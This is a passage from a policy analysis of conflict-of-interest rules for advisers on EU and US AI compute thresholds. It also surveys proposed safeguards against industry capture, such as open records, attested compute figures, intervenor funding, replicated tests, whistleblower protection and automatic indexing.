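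According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft of the rules required appointees to have no conflicts of interest, but the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. Officials therefore judge shares, research grants and family ties case by case.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had asked for the opposite. Its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, argues that officials can't manage conflicts of interest and must eliminate them, because AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks. The letter also warns that providers could overturn decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, as a drug company did in March 2024 in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. A company that objects to a new threshold may find it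 easier to attack an adviser's impartiality than the science, because EU judges give the Commission wide freedom on technical questions, as *Pfizer* shows.

### What members declare, and what happens next

Applicants had to list their jobs, consultancies, seats on boards and advisory bodies, research support and expert testimony from the past five years, if these involved an organisation with an interest in the panel's field. Research support included non-financial help and help to the applicant's whole institution. A professor whose department received free cloud computing from Google four years ago would have to declare it. Applicants also had to declare relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, children and parents.

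Applicants must list an investment only if it exceeds €10,000 in one company or carries at least 5% of the votes. The size of a holding may have little to do with how much its owner would gain from a decision. Suppose one expert owns €9,000 of shares in a small developer, and the shares would rise by 30% if a higher threshold exempted the developer's only model. Another owns €100,000 of shares in a large company, and those would rise by 0.1%. The first expert would gain €2,700 and the second €100, but only the second holding is above the limit. A careful applicant would still declare the first holding, because the regulation requires members to disclose any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them.

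A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If Commission officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment, or appoint the expert but keep them out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. If they don't, the AI Office can dismiss them, and the Commission then appoints a replacement, normally from a reserve list. The rules of the EU's food safety agency also provide for an annual written declaration and for spoken ones (EFSA, 2025).

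The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations, which is more than the FDA does for advisers whose relationships only give the appearance of a conflict. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions to exclude a member from a task, so outsiders may not see how it acts on the declarations. The declarations also stay online only while the member serves, and the Commission takes steps to keep them out of search results. Pham-Kanter needed years of disclosures to measure how financial ties related to FDA votes. Anyone who hopes to do the same for the AI panel will need to save copies of the declarations while members are still serving.

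### EU officials and special advisers

The EU's Staff Regulations apply to officials of the AI Office. Under Article 16, anyone who leaves must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years. If the job relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented. For a year after leaving, senior officials, roughly directors and above, may not in principle lobby their former colleagues on matters they handled. Article 16 also covers temporary and contract staff, including the technology specialists the AI Office has hired on such contracts.

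The job-move rules for Commission staff could stop an official who had prepared a new threshold from joining a developer that falls just above it. They don't apply to panel members, who aren't staff. After their term ends, members still have a duty of confidentiality to the Commission but don't need permission to take their next job.

The Commission also appoints special advisers under a third set of rules, and how strictly it screens an adviser depends on the post. In June, Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, would advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. Four civil society organisations complained. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page last updated in November, classes the complaint under conflicts of interest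 and transparency. Snabe has no formal say over the 10^25 threshold, but Siemens sells AI systems, so the panel's rules would probably have kept him off it.

### What US law forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive-branch employees from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company they are negotiating a job with count as their own. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison.

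Federal ethics regulations treat a rule as a "particular matter" if it is aimed at a small, identifiable class, even if it names no company. A threshold that only a few dozen developers could cross would probably qualify, and Section 208 would then cover an official who helped to write it. A broad policy for the whole economy would not qualify.

An employee with a conflict can sell the asset that causes it or stay out of the matter. The regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not shares in private companies. Otherwise the employee needs a written waiver, which is granted on the same two grounds that the FDA uses for its advisers. Anyone can request a copy of the waiver.

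Another exemption lets a temporary employee on an advisory committee work on a rule for a whole industry even if their main employer belongs to it, provided the rule doesn't affect that employer in some special way. The exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer. AI developers commonly pay researchers partly in shares, so most of their staff would still need a waiver.

Section 208 applies in full to CAISI's scientists, who are federal employees. It also applies to "special government employees", whom agencies may hire for up to 130 days a year. Under a separate ethics rule, an official who leaves a company should normally stay out of matters in which it is a party for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. A CAISI scientist who left Anthropic in January should not test its new model in June, but could help write a test that applies to every developer.

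Section 207 permanently bars former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf about a matter that involved specific parties and in which they took a substantial part. This ban would cover the test of one company's model but not a threshold, because a threshold applies to every developer. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, but this limit doesn't apply to temporary employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year. Section 207 generally doesn't forbid taking a new job or advising the new employer behind the scenes.

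The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership and open meetings for groups that include outsiders, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the council, ABC News reports. The Act doesn't apply to CAISI's own staff or to an agency that consults one professor.

These laws leave two gaps. Company employees who help CAISI design tests, as Scale AI's did for the chemistry questions, don't become federal employees by doing so, so Section 208 doesn't bind them. The laws also don't protect officials from political pressure. Article 68(4), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, bars EU panel members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. CAISI's scientists have no equivalent protection, and the government recently asked them to report informally to a White House office.

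### Job moves since 2024

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and the bodies that advise on or test AI:

| Date | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano, who once led a research team at OpenAI | Left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director | Left the government and later joined Anthropic |
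| March 2026 | David Sacks, a technology investor | Stepped down as White House AI adviser, then joined the President's science council |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | Lost the post of CAISI director within days |
| June 2026 | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Joined the EU's scientific panel |
| August 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's expert group | Joined Anthropic as chief global affairs officer |

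In 2025 the White House gave Sacks written waivers covering cryptocurrency and AI because it judged his remaining interests too small to affect his work. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that he gave up the adviser's post in March 2026, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he moved to the council. In the autumn he publicly attacked the 10^25 figure in Anthropic's draft bill. Neither Section 207 nor Section 208 restricts this kind of public argument.

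Accounts of Burns's departure differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and quotes no reason beyond a change of direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, with which it had clashed. If so, this went further than conflict law requires, since the ordinary rules would have let Burns give up any shares and stay out of Anthropic's own cases for a year.

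Cuéllar moved to Anthropic gradually. The California report came out in June 2025. In January 2026, while he was still president of the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, dates his full-time job to 4 August, fourteen months after the report. These dates don't show that he had any link to the company while the group was working. Federal and EU conflict-of-interest rules didn't apply to the group, which advised a state governor. Even the EU panel's rules would have allowed each step once his term had ended.

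### Ties that reach an adviser indirectly

Formal rules work best when a company pays a person directly, but much of the money in AI research reaches people indirectly. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, describes close links between the United Nations' AI panel and donors who had financed AI companies that the panel assessed. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a similar charge about Jason Matheny, who served in the White House in 2021 and 2022. According to the newspaper, Matheny used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and they pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny left the White House more than a year before the United States set its first AI threshold.

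Section 208 would not normally cover such a link, because a donor's shares don't belong to the researcher the donor funds. EU applicants must declare support from non-profits that have an interest in the panel's field, but they don't have to find out what those non-profits' donors own. A foundation may also have good reasons to support AI safety research that have nothing to do with its investments, so the tie is only a reason to look more closely at the advice.

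Free computing from AI developers is easier to trace than some other industry ties, but it is just as hard to judge whether it creates a conflict of interest. Academics need computing to study large models, and a company that provides it for free can stop. The EU requires panel members to declare it. Under Section 208, credits that a developer gives to a university laboratory would probably not disqualify a professor from advising on a threshold, because the threshold wouldn't directly change the university's finances. Testing organisations raise the same difficulty. METR, which evaluates leading models, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits.

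### One professor under both systems

A hypothetical professor advises a developer whose best model took 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train, just above the EU threshold. In return, the company has promised 2,000 shares, now worth €50 each. The shares are unvested until 2028, so the professor can't sell them before then and would lose them if the work ended. Regulators are considering raising the threshold to 10^26, which would free the company from the heavier duties.

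| Situation | EU scientific panel | US advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| The professor keeps the contract and the shares | Can't serve | May serve, but must stay out of the threshold decision without a waiver |
| The professor gives up both | May serve at once, after declaring the old contract | May serve at once |
| The professor ends the contract, but the company lets the shares vest anyway | Unclear | Same as keeping both |
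| The professor joins the company after advising | No restriction beyond confidentiality | May take the job; limits on lobbying rarely reach a general threshold |

The third case shows the weak point in the EU rules. The professor no longer works for the company but expects €100,000 from it under a share agreement. That agreement is a contract, so the Commission could treat it as disqualifying, but the professor could answer that it requires nothing in return and so doesn't affect independence. The question about investments covers current holdings, and an applicant might in good faith leave out shares not yet received. Only the final question, on anything else that could seem to undermine independence, clearly covers them. US law handles this case better because it counts any potential gain.

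US law is weaker on the fourth case. Section 208 applies as soon as the professor starts discussing a job with the company while still advising the government, but not if both sides wait until the committee has voted, even if the professor guessed that an offer would come.

### How scarce are independent experts?

The main argument against strict rules is that few people understand how developers train the strongest models, and most of those who do learned it while working for one. Companies publish little about their methods, and hardly anyone outside them can afford a run of 10^26 operations. On this view, an official who excludes everyone with a past or present tie to a developer will get advisers who know the subject only from published papers. Evidence from drug regulation gives this argument some support. Cooper and Riskind found that expertise on FDA committees fell sharply after Congress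 tightened the rules.

In its letter, ICCL argues that the Commission and the member states already fund the best academics and will have no difficulty finding impartial ones. But it also quotes a senior US antitrust official who thought truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare. Academics who live on Commission grants also depend on the Commission, and the EPA raised the same objection to its own grant holders in 2017.

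The Commission filled all 60 seats without anyone currently employed by a provider, so the strongest version of the scarcity argument is wrong. But that doesn't prove the panel's members know how companies count operations in a modern training run. Erben and colleagues had to get part of their evidence from company employees.

How much a regulator needs insiders depends on the question. Deciding whether a threshold should cover ten models or fifty takes judgement about risk and the regulator's budget, and experience of training models adds little. Checking whether a provider has left out a quarter of its operations requires someone who has done such counts before.

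This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs become 16 times bigger during a two-year waiting period, and methods change too. With a long wait, a regulator would therefore lose much of what it hoped to gain by hiring from industry, while any shares the expert kept could still be rising in value. Requiring experts to give up their shares removes the financial interest without that delay, but it is expensive for them, and some would refuse.

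A shortage of experts is a good reason for a regulator to hire former employees of AI developers, and to question current ones in public about how training works. It is a much weaker reason to let someone with shares in a developer vote on the threshold, because the regulator can exclude that person from the vote and still use their knowledge for everything else. A waiver makes sense only where nobody without a stake can do the particular task, and the agency should have to name the task and say whom else it asked.

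## Safeguards proposed against capture

Conflict-of-interest rules limit who may advise on an AI threshold, but companies also influence policy through people who own no company shares and never sit on an advisory panel. Researchers have begun to identify these forms of influence and propose ways to limit them. No regulator has yet tried the proposals on an AI threshold, so nearly all the evidence for them comes from other fields.

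### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts, mostly American, included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

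| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies' money and computing power shape what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold unfavourable facts and publicise favourable ones |
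| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to people with technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and host events with news outlets |

Strategic disclosure, a form of information management, is the main way to influence a compute threshold. One EU researcher described industry attempts to raise the AI Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that Stigler emphasised.

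The counts show how many interviews raised each channel, but a channel raised in every interview may still change few decisions. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes capture hard to diagnose.

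Later work has broadened the list of channels without measuring their effects. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles selected from coverage of the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or disputing existing laws. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News articles also miss any lobbying that reporters did not discover.

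Research on preventing capture is at an early stage, Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 book. They think prevention is probably possible, since some agencies seem to have resisted industry better than others, but they found few studies of which tools make the difference. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. Moss and Carpenter think only strong capture could justify abolishing regulation, and they suspect such capture is rare.

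### A public record of submissions and their data

A regulator reviewing a threshold could publish every submission, notes of every meeting and the data behind each claim, so that outsiders could redo the analysis. This would counter private persuasion and selective evidence. US agencies already post most comments on proposed rules online.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The researchers found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments alone. But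 the study counted citations and excluded attached reports, so it doesn't show how often companies supply measurements.

Publishing comments doesn't make regulators act on them. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

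A company can get around an open record by filing a bland paper and making its real case by telephone, so the record has to cover calls and meetings too. A company can also submit more documents than officials have time to read. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough.

The record should also include companies' own safety policies, because companies may cite them as a reason to relax the law. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of these policies. One version required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute". The developer later replaced that trigger with reports every three to six months, and announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the trigger.

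### Compulsory and attested compute figures

A regulator could learn about models on both sides of a threshold by requiring developers to report the training compute of every model above a much lower number, such as 10^24 operations. A named executive would sign each figure and be legally liable if they knew it was false. American law has required this of the heads of listed companies for financial reports since 2002.

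Regulators would also need ways to check the figures. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest reviewing computer logs, tracking chips from factory to user and checking the identity of customers who buy computing. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, a much more drastic aim than classifying models. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly changes to chips, aren't ready. Log reviews and customer checks would be useful for a threshold even without the other measures.

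If a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, half at each of two cloud companies, both companies can truthfully report 6 × 10^24. A regulator that doesn't combine the reports then sees nothing above 10^25. An executive can also honestly sign a low figure if the counting rules leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data or train the base model.

Outside auditors could help, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, regulators would have to rely on the company's word for an attested figure, backed by a penalty if it is false, which is still more than they get from a voluntary announcement.

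### Published reasons for rejecting advice

A duty to explain departures from expert advice, like the one in the Clean Air Act, makes it harder to change a threshold for reasons officials would not defend in public. A regulator can avoid the duty by not asking its experts, or by deciding on grounds it never raised with them, as the FDA did with aducanumab. A law could prevent both by letting advisers choose their own questions and requiring the regulator to consult them again if its reasoning changes.

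When scientists disagree, a regulator can more easily write convincing reasons for its decision, because it can cite a respectable paper for almost any choice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them, others reject them, and a third group would use them only in combination with closer measures of risk. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, develop a consensus among scientists. That would make unsupported departures from the consensus more obvious, provided companies didn't shape it. Wei and colleagues count influence over major AI conferences among the benefits that companies can get from funding academic institutions.

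### Paying public-interest groups to take part

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue in *Tripartism* that a regulator that deals with the same companies for years learns to cooperate with them, which is useful, but that the close relationship also encourages capture. Rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion makes capture harder but also damages cooperation. They propose keeping the relationship and giving a public-interest group power as a third party. Their model also implies that some capture is desirable, because an agency that sympathises with companies is less tempted to treat cooperative ones harshly.

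They call their case "purely theoretical" but give a practical example. In the early 1980s an Australian federation of consumer groups sat on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body had reason to warn the federation about important issues, because the federation would probably have found out anyway and made political trouble. A group that could join at any time may therefore have some influence even when it stays away.

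In California utility cases, a group that contributes substantially to a decision of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can claim the cost of taking part, which the utility pays and recovers from customers. The February 2026 edition of CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists claims from a few thousand dollars to about $3.09 million, the amount The Utility Reform Network requested in February 2025. Payment can take longer than a small group without savings could wait. The August edition includes a $35,500 claim from October 2024 that staff were still handling 22 months later.

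California's separate scheme for paying groups to take part in insurance rate cases shows how this kind of funding can go wrong. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reports that one group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1.4 million in 2025. That was almost 97% of the money awarded that year, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). The Answer San Diego's *‘Rewarding delay:’ CA insurance ‘intervenor’ collected big fees in ‘25* reports critics' claim that the fees reward delay. Fixed grants would remove any reward for prolonging a case, but the regulator would have to pay before it knew whether the group had contributed anything. The payments show that such schemes bring outsiders into proceedings, but they don't show that decisions improve as a result.

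When this safeguard is applied to AI thresholds, its weakest point is the choice of group. A regulator could pick a friendly one, and developers could fund one that appears independent, as drug companies have done with patient groups. Interests opposed to AI could also fund such groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names education, healthcare, law and the media among the fields whose economic interests AI may threaten. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, concludes that they underestimate the influence of interest groups and that their reforms would probably not make regulation serve the public better. Requiring groups to disclose their funding and paying several groups with different views would help.

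### A critic inside the agency

Moss and Carpenter list "devil's advocates" within agencies among the tools for preventing capture. An official or small team would write the strongest case against a proposed threshold change, and the regulator would publish it with the decision. This targets cultural capture, in which officials adopt the industry's outlook and sincerely believe its preferred rule is best. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot prevent this, because it can happen without anyone receiving money. Many experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought targeted measures against cultural capture were unlikely to work.

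An agency required to appoint an internal critic could choose a weak one or treat the exercise as a formality, and a critic who wants promotion has reason to be mild. The FDA's statistician publicly opposed aducanumab without any special title, and the agency approved the drug anyway. That case suggests an internal critic does more to inform outsiders than to stop a determined agency. When a threshold is under review, the critic should argue against keeping the current number as well as against changing it, since doing nothing also favours some companies.

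### Independent replication of company tests

Officials or outside evaluators could repeat the tests that a company cites when it asks for a higher threshold. Replication is meant to counter selective reporting, and it has the best evidence of any safeguard in this section. For example, CAISI's tests showed DeepSeek's V4 Pro much further behind American models than the company's chosen benchmarks had.

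An independent test result has legal or practical consequences only if a rule provides for them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in two of ten. OpenAI's policy classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and required extra safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber ability, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no protocol.

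Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. If the two models were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A regulator replicating tests near a legal threshold would need many more runs, which would take up scarce staff time.

Companies can weaken replication by giving testers little time or a restricted version of the model, or by choosing a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want findings to expire once a model has changed in ways that matter. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators sell their services to AI companies under government oversight, but acknowledges that those regulators might help their customers cheat. The government could watch five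 or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, but a few colluding regulators could mislead it about the whole industry.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about omitted operations or buried test results that do not appear in any document sent to a regulator. Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation for reporting them. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to reports of breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel, but it is too new to have a track record. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* called for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The draft concerns enforcement against AI systems, so stronger protection there would not necessarily help someone with evidence about a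 threshold.

Evidence that a threshold is wrong often involves no breach of the law. An engineer may discover that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations can plan a cyberattack, even though the company has met all its legal duties. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a substantial danger even without a breach, but only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Staff at a developer just below that threshold, who could best show that it misses dangerous models, don't get that protection.

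A rival or a disgruntled employee could send a misleading tip, and a company can reduce leaks by telling fewer people. A regulator should therefore treat a tip as a reason to inspect, and set the threshold based on what inspectors find.

### Automatic indexing

An indexed threshold changes by a formula written into the law, so companies have no yearly decision to lobby over. The United States already uses one for mergers, requiring companies to notify the government of deals above a certain size, which officials adjust every year in line with national income. Government statisticians calculate that index, so merging companies can't influence it, but AI developers could influence a compute index by disclosing information strategically.

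The choice of formula can matter more than the yearly adjustments. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows fourfold in a year, while better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to 40% of its previous level. An index that follows the largest models would raise a threshold of 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation, which would lower it to 4 × 10^24. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of ten. Indexing therefore shifts lobbying to the legislators' choice of formula, and a mistake in the formula recurs every year.

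### Where the safeguards conflict

Open records conflict with security and trade secrets, as the dispute over the classified US hacking test shows. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving regulators the full one in some cases. The public then has to trust the regulator, which companies may have captured. A paid public-interest group could read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, but it couldn't explain to its members why it had agreed to a threshold. *Tripartism* notes that critics have faulted rules negotiated among the US EPA, industry and campaigners for resembling a "closed shop".

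Whistleblowers need anonymity, but a public record is supposed to show where evidence came from. If officials publish the results of an inspection instead of the tip that prompted it, the company can answer the evidence without learning who reported it.

Indexing conflicts with the duty to give reasons, since a formula that nobody may override leaves nothing for experts to advise on. Legislators could instead let the index change the threshold by default and allow the regulator to depart from it only with published reasons. Companies would no longer gain from delay, as they do under a fixed number, but the regulator would regain some of the discretion that indexing was meant to remove.

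Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation could slow AI policy too much. A short delay does modest harm when a regulator is revising a threshold, because training compute may grow by about 40% during a three-month consultation, far less than the tenfold changes under discussion. Speed matters much more when one model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, but the EU can designate that model individually in the meantime.
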